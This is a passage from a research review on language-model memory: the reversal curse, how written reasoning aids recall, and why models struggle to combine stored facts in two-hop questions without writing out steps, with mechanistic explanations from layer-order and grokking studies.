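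Failures of recall also reduce models' storage lead over people. Gemma 3 4B directly recalled about a quarter of the Wikipedia facts it had encoded. If a model with 8 billion parameters could use only a quarter of what it stores, its estimated 29-fold lead over a person would shrink to about sevenfold. This calculation is rough because Wikipedia facts are not a fair sample of everything a model stores, and because it doesn't deduct what people store but can't recall.

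### The reversal curse

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave this type of failure its name. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce A when asked about B.

To study it, the researchers invented facts that could not have been in any model's training data, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They then trained GPT-3 further on 30 paraphrases of each fact. The name always came before the description in one set of facts and after it in another.

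| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-3 learned a set of facts in which the name came first. When the researchers reversed the order, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on other facts in both orders.

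The evidence from real people is harder to interpret. GPT-4 named a parent for 79% of the celebrities the researchers asked about, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could explain some of the difference. But Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same pattern.

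When "A is B" is in its context, GPT-4 readily infers that B is A. The reversal fails only when the model has to retrieve the fact from its parameters.

The reversal curse follows fairly directly from how pretraining works. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a sentence that runs from A to B trains a model to predict B after seeing A, but not A after seeing B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model. In that model, if training includes only forward facts, the parameters that would hold the reversed facts stay at zero, and the right answer scores no higher than any wrong one.

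One remedy is to train on every text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than models trained normally with the same amount of computing.

Another remedy is to hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry tried this with invented celebrities in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026). Ordinary training gave close to 0% accuracy on reversed questions. A model trained purely on filling gaps reached 86.4%, and a standard language model trained with some gap-filling examples reached 45.0%. But accuracy fell to 0% if the researchers never hid the item that the reversed question asked for.

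Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal states when answering forward and reversed questions. In the standard language model with gap-filling, a simple classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts. The model seemed to have stored the fact separately for each direction instead of learning that the two sentences mean the same thing, though the classifier could have missed a more complicated connection.

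### Recognising the reversed answer

In tests on Wikipedia facts, nearly all of the 13 models recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed. In the multiple-choice version, however, nine did better on reversed questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models do store the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

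Another possible explanation is that the model works from the answer choices. A reversed multiple-choice question gives the name Bobby Paterson and lists the band Love and Money among the possible answers. The model can start from the band, recall its bassist in the usual direction and match that name to the one in the question. It could pass the test this way without having stored any link from Paterson to the band. We can't tell from the multiple-choice results which explanation is right.

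The reversal curse is much weaker for real facts than for invented ones. GPT-5 scored 74% on reversed questions and 83% on forward ones, whereas GPT-3 scored almost zero on reversed ones. Web pages often state a well-known fact in both orders, so a model may have learned each direction separately. The curse could still be severe for facts that appear in only one order.

### Why it helps to write first

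Written reasoning helped models trained to reason answer these questions, even though each question needs only one fact and not a series of steps. It recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall without it, compared with less than 20% of the facts that the model had not encoded. This suggests that written reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

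It also helped most where direct recall was weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, recall of obscure facts rose by 20.1 percentage points and recall of popular ones by 11.3. In GPT-5, the gap between forward and reversed questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

Reasoning helps recall partly because writing it out gives the model more computation before it answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reasoning can be switched off. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of 1,000 factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, even though it contains no information. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered, but beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made results on the first set worse.

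Real reasoning still did better than filler, especially when the researchers gave the model up to 100 attempts at each question. They suspected that the facts a model writes down help it recall related ones, much as thinking of a person's job can bring back their name. To test this, they collected the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning switched off. It did much better with the list than with filler of a similar length.

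For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly when given only the first nine kings. When given filler instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

However, the model may make up some of the facts it writes down. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the checkable facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of the difference is probably because hard questions cause both false facts and wrong answers. But across different attempts at the same question, reasoning with false facts still led to fewer correct answers.

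Models also don't use written reasoning for recall as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recall facts better if the user tells them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve their recall. In the Google study, models without special training in reasoning gained less from it. When the researchers told Gemma 3 models to reason, the models more often found the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but they became less consistent.

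### Training that makes facts usable

Whether a model can recall a fact depends partly on how the training text presented it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

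With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with the sentences in a different order, it answered 96.6%. It answered 41% when only the wording varied and 70% when the same sentences appeared in five different orders.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifiers could almost never read the employer from the person's name alone, but they could read it just before the employer was due to appear. The model had tied the employer to the sentences before it, and a question containing only the name leaves those sentences out. The birth date, which always came straight after the name,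 was the easiest fact to recall, at 33%. When the biographies varied, the classifiers could read nearly all six facts from the name alone.

This may be why obscure facts are hard to recall, since they probably appear in fewer wordings and orders. It also fits the Google study, in which 104 comparisons showed no significant difference between questions in Wikipedia's wording and in everyday wording. Most of those facts probably appear in the training data in many forms. Not every fact needs its own variations, though. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied only some people's biographies, recall improved for the others too.

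*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, ICLR 2026) found that a model can learn facts by rote first and become able to use them later. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on pairs of invented names, with 100 pairs for each of five relations, such as "mother". A meaningless symbol joined the names in each pair, and the training text didn't show which relation it stood for. After 20 passes through the data, the model answered ordinary questions about the pairs with 36% accuracy. The researchers then trained it on 50 of the pairs for each relation, with a normal question in place of the symbol. After one pass, accuracy on differently worded questions rose to 76%.

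In another test, with 100 facts about authors, one pair and one question were enough to reach about 75% accuracy after eight passes. More rote learning beforehand improved the results. With 50 pairs, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three passes of rote learning and 98% after ten.

These results seem to contradict those of Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models could not use what they had memorised from a single biography. One likely reason is the form of the facts. In the rote pairs, the answer came directly after the name and a symbol, so the model could associate it only with those, whereas most facts in the biographies came after several other sentences. The Qwen model had also already learned what a mother or an author was from ordinary pretraining.

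Reversed questions remained difficult even with this method. After the model had learned the facts by rote, Wu and colleagues trained it on reversed questions for some of the facts about mothers and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 0% to only 26%, compared with 100% when the original fact was in the context.

### Does human recall fail in the same way?

People also store things they can't immediately produce. In the tip-of-the-tongue state, someone is sure they know a word but can't find it, and thinking about related things often brings it back. Calderon and colleagues compare this to how written reasoning helps a model. They also point out that people often expect to recognise an answer they can't recall, which resembles the models' better results on reversed questions when the answer is among the options.

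Psychologists have found that people, too, generally recall sequences less well in reverse. Most of us, for example, recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as extreme as the one in their experiment. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally also answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?"

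None of these researchers gave people and models the same test. It would be hard to do so with the Wikipedia facts, because we don't know which ones a person has read, and few people could continue an encyclopedia article from memory even if they knew the fact in it. Researchers could avoid this problem by teaching people and models the same invented facts in one order, then testing both groups on forward questions, reversed questions and multiple choice. They would have to decide how much practice to allow, since GPT-3 saw 30 paraphrases of each fact and a person might need only one. Without such an experiment, we can say that both people and models fail to recall things they have stored, but not which fails more often.

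## Can a model combine stored facts without writing out the steps?

To answer "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" without writing out the steps, a model has to recall who the director was and use that to recall his birth year. Language models do this much less reliably than they recall the same facts one at a time. Newer models are better at it. On one set of such questions, GPT-4 got about one in ten right and Gemini 3 Pro got six in ten.

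### The compositionality gap

In 2023 Ofir Press and colleagues proposed measuring the problem with the "compositionality gap". They asked models two-hop questions, and also asked about each of the two facts separately. The gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both facts right. If a model gets both facts right for 100 questions but answers only 60 of those questions correctly, its gap is 40%.

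In the GPT-3 family, larger models, up to 175 billion parameters, knew more single facts but did not get correspondingly better at joining them, so the gap did not shrink. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews later results, which have varied with the subject of the questions and how researchers tested the models.

One reason the gap is easy to misread is that a model may recall a fact on one occasion and not on the next. Suppose it recalls each fact on 95% of attempts. If composing cost nothing, it would answer a two-hop question correctly with a probability of

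0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025,

or about 90%. The other 10% would look like a failure to compose, even though the model had no trouble composing. The table gives the same calculation for other recall rates and longer chains.

| Recall of each fact | Two facts | Four facts | Six facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% |

The calculation assumes that each attempt at recall is independent. If a model instead always recalled 95% of the facts and never recalled the rest, testing the facts separately would remove every question it couldn't answer, and the gap would be zero. So a gap of 10% might come from unreliable recall alone, but a gap of 40% implies either very unreliable recall or difficulty combining the facts.

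If a model recalls the individual facts unreliably, the gap between its ability to recall facts and its ability to combine them looks larger than it is. The gap looks too small when the model can answer without combining anything, for example because it has read *Jaws* and 1946, the birth year of the film's director, Steven Spielberg, on the same page.

### Closing off the shortcuts

In 2025 Sohee Yang and colleagues published a set of questions called SOCRATES. They tried to remove shortcuts by dropping questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions a model could answer by guessing. The check for shortcuts is only approximate, because nobody outside the AI companies can search the full training text of commercial models. The best models combined the facts correctly about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about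 5% of the time when it was a year.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on fictional facts, so that a model could beat chance only by combining them. The models could answer questions that required two facts if they wrote out the steps. They could also answer without doing so if the two facts had appeared together in training or were in the user's prompt. They failed completely when they had learned the facts separately and had to answer without written steps.

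Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, got a similar result with small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography named a friend and an enemy, so the models could be asked two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. The models answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, so they should have answered about 94% of two-hop questions correctly if combining facts added no errors. They answered only about 1% correctly unless pretraining had included combined facts about the same people.

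These experiments show that a model can reliably recall two facts and still be unable to combine them. They are weak evidence of how often this happens with real facts. Karmim and colleagues' largest model had only 774 million parameters, and facts that a large model learns in a short round of training after pretraining may be harder to combine than facts that appeared throughout pretraining.

### Checking that the facts are stable

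Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, accounted for facts that models recall unreliably. They collected 79 historical dates, such as the invention of the telephone in 1876, and asked models about each one in four wordings. They then built questions that each needed 2 to 11 of these facts. They counted a question only if the model had got every wording right for every fact in it and had also answered the matching sub-questions one at a time.

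The stricter check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that would have passed a check of the sub-questions alone. But it lowered the models' failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unreliable knowledge of the individual facts therefore explains some of the compositionality gap in these models, but most of the gap remains.

The researchers also found that models that know the facts about equally well can differ greatly in how well they combine them. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 88–90% of the questions about single facts correctly. They then had to say which of two events, more than 50 years apart, came first. Among questions that passed both checks, Qwen3-8B failed on none, Qwen2.5-7B on 12% and DeepHermes 3 on 47%.

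Those percentages come from only 17 to 25 questions per model. On a larger set of 360 short questions, the failure rates were 0%, 10.8% and 16.4%. The models rank in the same order, but the 47% looks like a result of the small sample or the particular questions. All the failure rates are probably too high. Another AI model graded the answers, and when one of the researchers checked a sample of 225 that included many borderline cases, the AI had accepted only 57% of the answers that the researcher accepted.

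*Composition Collapse* asked models for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer, so it also isn't strictly a test of immediate answers. A model that wrongly put the telephone after powered flight could have written down both dates first.

### From memory and from the prompt

If the difficulty is in combining facts, it should matter whether the facts are stored in the model's parameters or given in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on 15 open models with written reasoning switched off. It gives the most detail on three leading models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families.

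The facts came from Wikidata, a public database. The researchers chose 30 relations with a single right answer, such as director, father or birth year, and linked facts about well-known people and things into chains of one to six hops. The *Jaws* question is one of their examples. They removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent items, or in which a later item appeared in the name of an earlier one, as "Oxford" does in "University of Oxford". This left 200 chains of each length.

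They used the chains in three tests. To test memory, they asked the question alone and counted a chain only if the model had correctly answered a separate question about each fact in it. To test how the model used facts in the prompt, they stated the facts but replaced all the names with invented ones, so the model couldn't rely on memory. They also added 16 decoy chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right chain from its start. In the third test, they again put the facts in the prompt among 16 decoys but kept the real names, so the model could use both memory and the prompt.

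All three models answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt. From memory, they answered 37–64% correctly, although they had stored every fact. With four or more hops, they never answered more than 12% correctly from memory.

Unreliable recall does not convincingly explain these scores. For it to produce a score of 64%, a model would have to recall each fact only 80% of the time, and for 37%, only 61%, even though it had just answered a question about each fact. The explanation fits longer chains even less well. A model with 80% recall should get 41% of the four-hop questions right, more than three times the best score. Unlike Yu and colleagues, Detkov and colleagues did not test each fact in several wordings, so some unreliably recalled facts probably passed their check, but such facts would have to be very common to explain the scores.

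The true scores for composing from memory may be even lower. Wikidata doesn't link *Jaws* directly to 1946, but web pages do, and the researchers' filter would not have caught that.

Even with the facts in the prompt, accuracy fell as the chains got longer. Kimi answered 99% of three-hop questions correctly, 81% with four hops, 58% with five and 29% with six. DeepSeek was at chance by five hops and Nemotron by six. The models did best on long chains when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, with 36–71% correct at six hops. They thus did much better with memory and prompt together than with either alone, possibly because a model that loses its place in the chain can still rule out answers that make no sense, such as a film when the question asks for a year.

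### When the prompt is not enough

The second part of *ImplicitHop* shows that models can also be bad at combining facts given in the prompt. The prompt listed every link in a random network of 50 to 60 nodes, each with a two-letter name. The model answered questions about the nodes exactly one, two or three hops from a starting node. "Exactly two hops" excludes any node that also has a direct link to the start.

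| Task | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one node at this distance | 99–100% | 9–40% | 12–24% |
| Count the nodes at this distance | 43–69% | 16% or less | 16% or less |
| List all the nodes at this distance | 71–100% | 12% or less | 12% or less |

When asked only whether a given node was at the stated distance, the models were right 93–100% of the time at one hop and 49–56% at three hops, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

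Guessing a correct node is also easier than it looks. With an average of three links per node, roughly 8 nodes are exactly two hops away and roughly 15 are exactly three. A random choice would be right about 14% of the time at two hops and 28% at three hops, where the models did no better.

The same models had followed two-hop chains of Wikidata facts in the prompt without a mistake. The difference is probably that a chain has one way forward at each step, while each node in the network leads to several others, and the model has to exclude any it could have reached in fewer steps. Whether a model can combine two pieces of information in its prompt thus depends on how many others it has to keep track of.

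The ability to join two facts in a prompt also depends on the model. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) describes tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. One test used what the paper calls "arguably the simplest two-hop question", in seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three state that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last is a question about someone's birth year. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three years, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. Yu and colleagues likewise found that, with all the facts in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B answered more than three-quarters of 36 questions wrongly, although it had answered all their sub-questions correctly. The perfect scores in *ImplicitHop* come from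 much larger models, so this ability seems to develop late as models get larger, and not every language model has it.

### How far commercial models have come

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) tested commercial models in January 2026. "Latent" and "no-CoT" both mean that the model must answer immediately, without written reasoning.

Most of the questions use a number to link unrelated facts. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Probably no web page connects Tesla's death to radon, so a shortcut is unlikely. Each type of question also has many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score less than 5%. One three-hop question adds the atomic number of lanthanum to 1900 and asks on what day of the month that year's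 winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature was born. The model has to recall that lanthanum's atomic number is 57, that Albert Camus won the prize in 1957, and that Camus was born on 7 November.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

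With four hops, every model was at or near chance.

As filler, Greenblatt put a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. This gives the model more computation, but the count is the same for every question, so the model can't use it to record that Tesla died at 86. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. Greenblatt still counts these as immediate answers, because the model has to start its response with the answer. Anyone who disagrees can use the lower figures, which are also much better than GPT-4's.

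Some of the benefit of filler may come from better recall rather than from composition. Gekhman and colleagues found that a repeated, uninformative sentence helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall single facts, which would also raise scores on two-hop questions.

A similar doubt applies to the comparison with GPT-4. Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the single-fact questions, and it got 99.7% right. If combining facts added no errors, it should have scored about 99% with two hops, but it did worse than Opus 4's 31%. This is strong evidence that it has difficulty combining facts. There was no such check for GPT-4, which may not have known some of the facts. The rise from 9.7% to 60% therefore probably reflects improvements in both knowledge and the ability to combine facts.

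The scores for Gemini 3 Pro are also less certain than the others, because users can't switch its reasoning off. To get around this, Greenblatt wrote the beginning of the model's reply for it and showed it 20 examples of questions with immediate answers. Any reply that came back with reasoning counted as wrong. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Gemini may sometimes have reasoned without OpenRouter passing the reasoning on, which would make the scores too high. Greenblatt puts the chance of a large error of this kind at a bit less than 10%, partly because Gemini failed the four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easy. The scores could also be too low, because the model was answering in a way it had not been trained for.

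Scores also depend on which facts the questions use, so no single percentage describes how well a model combines facts. On a selection of two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

### Adding two facts is easier than following a chain

Some questions need two facts, which the model can recall in any order. Greenblatt asked models to add pairs of numbers, such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died and the number of crusades to the Holy Land. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right with filler, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% with the question repeated five times. These scores are close to the 90% we would expect from a model that recalls each fact 95% of the time and makes no errors in combining them.

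In a chain, the model can't start looking for the second fact until it has found the first. Models were better at adding the answers to several questions than at following a chain of the same length, though the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected. Much of the compositionality gap may come from difficulty using one recalled fact to find another, rather than difficulty combining facts in general. The date questions in *Composition Collapse* are closer to addition, since the model can recall both dates separately and then compare them. This may be why Qwen3-8B could answer all the two-date questions that passed the checks, even though it is a small model.

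In a well-known prediction from January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao suggested that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao turned this into a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether, by 2026, a model would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The answer is 92 + 76 = 168. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got it right in all 128 attempts.

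In a harder question, Gao asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The model has to do the sum and then use the result to find lead, element 82. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 80% of attempts with filler and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

Greenblatt concludes that Gao was wrong on both counts. The first conclusion is hard to dispute, because the 85.7% and 89.0% come from newly generated questions. Gao's own questions were of the same kind but had been public for three years, so a model might have seen them in training. The second conclusion is less certain, because only one model could do it, it needed filler to do it reliably, and the cube made the question unusually easy. On other questions of this type, Gemini 3 Pro got 36.0% right and Opus 4.5 got 7.3%.

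Models released later in 2026 can follow longer chains. In an informal comparison, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 24 questions at least 20 times each without any written reasoning. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. In one question, the models had to work out which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. The inventor is again Tesla, so the answer is boron, element 5. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through the city where Albert Einstein was born, Astra was right 20% of the time.

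These questions were written by hand to find the limits of the two models, so the percentages don't measure how Astra would do on an ordinary set. Astra also reportedly passes a token through some of the same layers more than once, which would give it more steps of computation in a single forward pass than an ordinary model of the same size. Even so, a model that answers immediately can now answer four-hop questions at least some of the time, whereas every model in Greenblatt's test failed at them.

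### Would people do any better?

Neither Detkov and colleagues nor Greenblatt gave their questions to people, and there seems to be no experiment in which people and models had to answer the same two-hop questions immediately. Such an experiment would be hard to run fairly because most people would fail for lack of knowledge. Few know how old Tesla was when he died or which element has atomic number 86.

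It is also unclear what "immediately" should mean for a person, because a forward pass is a fixed amount of computation, not a length of time. Someone who knows both facts might take three seconds to say "radon", silently thinking "eighty-six" along the way. That person has used an intermediate step in much the same way as a model that writes one down. If silent thought counts as written reasoning, the right comparison is with a model that may reason first. Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions right under that condition. Comparing people with a model that must answer immediately would require some way to stop them from thinking through the steps silently.

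Psychologists partly solve this problem by having participants repeat a word aloud, so that they can't easily talk to themselves. Researchers could teach people and models the same invented facts, then ask two-hop questions under a short time limit while the human participants repeat a word. They should compare each group's score with the product of its own recall rates for the two facts, since people would probably forget more of them.

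Without such a test, there is little direct evidence that models combine facts worse than people do when answering immediately. The scores show that models fall far short of what their own recall would predict. We expect a person to find the *Jaws* question easy because we are used to people having a moment to think of Spielberg first.

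## Why does combining stored facts fail, and what training helps?

When a model has to answer the *Jaws* question immediately, it sends the question through its layers once and can't go back to an earlier layer. By the time it has identified the director as Steven Spielberg, some of its layers have already run. If only those layers hold Spielberg's birth year, the model can't reach the answer, even though both facts are stored in it. The rest of the problem seems to come from training, because ordinary models mostly learn to use a fact as the second step of a chain only if it appeared as a second step in their training text.

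### One trip through the layers

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which each layer works in two steps. The first step, attention, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The second processes each token separately, and models seem to look up most of their facts during this step. Each layer has its own parameters, so if training has stored a fact only in layer 8, the model can use it only while the text is passing through that layer.

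Suppose a model with 32 layers has to continue the text "The birth year of the director of *Jaws* is". In the early layers, at the token for *Jaws*, it looks up the director, Steven Spielberg. In the middle layers, attention carries information about Spielberg to the last token, "is". The remaining layers have to find his birth year.

If the model works out "Spielberg" in layer 12 but stores his birth year only in layer 8, it fails to combine the two facts because the name arrives four layers too late. The same model can still complete "The birth year of Steven Spielberg is", because the name is in the text from the start and passes through layer 8.

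### Looking for the bridge entity

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for these stages in six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used two-hop questions built from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model could still answer with part of it missing, for instance when given only "The spouse of *Imagine* is".

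To find out what a model had worked out by a given layer, the researchers copied its internal state for one token into a different prompt. That prompt listed short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, with the copied state in place of the next item. The model then described whatever the state represented. If it wrote about John Lennon, they counted Lennon as present in that layer.

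For questions the model answered correctly, the table gives the average layer at which the bridge entity first appeared at the end of "the performer of *Imagine*", and the average layer at which the answer first appeared at the last token. The final column is for questions the model got wrong even though it had stored both facts.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity appears | Answer appears | Failures fixed by feeding a later state back |
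|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 62% |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared before the answer. If models fail because the bridge entity appears too late, it should appear later on questions they get wrong than on those they get right. It did in four models, by 0.2 to 3 layers, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

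The last column comes from a more direct test, which Biran and colleagues call back-patching. They took the internal state of the last token from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer and ran the model from there, so that the state went through the layers in between again. This fixed 36–62% of the failures. Doing the same with the state from the end of the first description fixed 32–66%.

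These percentages are upper bounds, because the researchers counted a failure as fixed if any combination of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, so some of the successes may be luck. The method also can't be used to answer real questions, because it requires knowing in advance which combination to pick. Still, many of the failed questions needed only another pass through parameters the model already had.

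Other evidence fits this order of events less well. At the last token in three of the Llama models, the answer appeared in an earlier layer than the bridge entity. This could be an accident of measurement, because the averages cover different sets of questions, but *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports the same pattern more systematically. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer was readable in an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, and such reversals became more common as chains got longer. In these cases, the models may associate the question directly with the answer, or they may find the bridge entity early but hold it in a form that the researchers' tools can't read.

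### Putting the facts in the right order

If the order of the layers were the only obstacle, models should do better than they do. If facts were scattered at random through the layers, the first fact a question needs would come before the second about half the time, so a model would answer about 50% of two-hop questions correctly, and more if it stored some facts in several places. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) make this calculation in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, where their models scored no better than chance on pairs of new facts.

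They also tried to make the model store the facts in the right order across its layers. The new facts were of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained Llama 3 8B on the marriages while allowing only layers 0 to 12 to change, then on the birthplaces while allowing only layers 12 to 24 to change, and finally on example two-hop questions with every layer free to change. The model still couldn't answer questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. This training also made the model worse at recalling the individual facts, which weakens the test, but composition stayed near zero even though recall was well above zero.

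In another attempt, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 whenever it read a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the people in its training examples but not for anyone else.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the form of the bridge entity matters as well as its timing. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. The model's internal state before writing a name may be quite different from its state after reading one. If so, a later layer could store Hay's birthplace but fail to retrieve it when "Hay" is represented in the form used for output.

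### Composition after very long training

Several groups have trained small models from scratch on invented facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer model on facts about 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities, which makes 40,000 facts. The training data included all of these facts and 273,600 two-hop compositions. The compositions used only 95% of the facts, so the model saw the other 2,000 only on their own.

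After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but had never answered more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it was nearly perfect on new questions about facts that had appeared in compositions. This is another case of grokking, which Song and Ye saw in modular division.

On chains made from the 2,000 other facts, accuracy was zero, and it was still zero after 2 million steps.

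The amount each solution has to store helps to explain both results. A model that memorises its training data stores 40,000 facts and 273,600 compositions, a total of 313,600 items. A model that composes needs one copy of each fact in its lower layers for the first step and another in its upper layers for the second, which is at most 80,000 items. Training includes a mild pressure towards smaller parameters, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less. When Wang and colleagues increased this pressure, the model learned to compose sooner.

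The same count explains the zero, because a second copy of a fact is useful in training only if that fact appears as the second step of a composition. The 2,000 other facts never did, so nothing in training pushed the model to copy them into its upper layers.

The model learned faster when each fact appeared in more compositions. With 18 compositions per fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished learning its training data. Adding more facts while keeping the number of compositions per fact the same did not change the delay or the zero score. Larger models needed fewer steps but ended up with the same abilities.

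A different task shows that the difficulty comes from having to look up one fact after the other. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two entities, such as which of two people is older. This also takes two facts, but the model can look up both ages at once in its lower layers and compare them in its upper ones. It needs no second copy of the facts, and it could compare entities whose ages had never appeared in a comparison. This may be why commercial models are so much better at adding two recalled numbers than at following a chain of facts.

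The researchers then set a comparison task that required searching about 28,000 facts for two intermediate entities. A small model trained for long enough got 99.3% right. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the facts in their prompts, got 37.3% at best, where guessing would get a third. Those two models are long out of date, but the result shows how well a model can combine facts stored in its parameters after enough of the right training.

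### What the upper layers learn

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* used almost the same set-up to find out which of the two facts causes the failure. As before, 38,000 of the facts appeared in compositions during training and 2,000 did not. The researchers tested all four combinations of first and second facts from these two groups. The model learned to answer new questions when both facts had appeared in compositions, and later it also improved when only the second had. It never learned to answer when the second fact was one of the 2,000, regardless of which group the first came from.

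The model seems to fail because facts that appear only on their own don't train its upper layers to look up answers. When the model answers a question about a single fact, it has already found the answer by layer 5 of 8, and the remaining layers only turn that answer into an output. The researchers could closely imitate these layers with a single linear transformation, which is too simple to look anything up.

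To test this explanation, they trained the upper layers again on the 2,000 facts, this time supplying the subject and relation as internal states instead of words. The training included no two-hop questions. Accuracy on the chains that had always failed still rose substantially, so the upper layers could learn to look up these facts when trained on internal states.

### New facts and familiar ones

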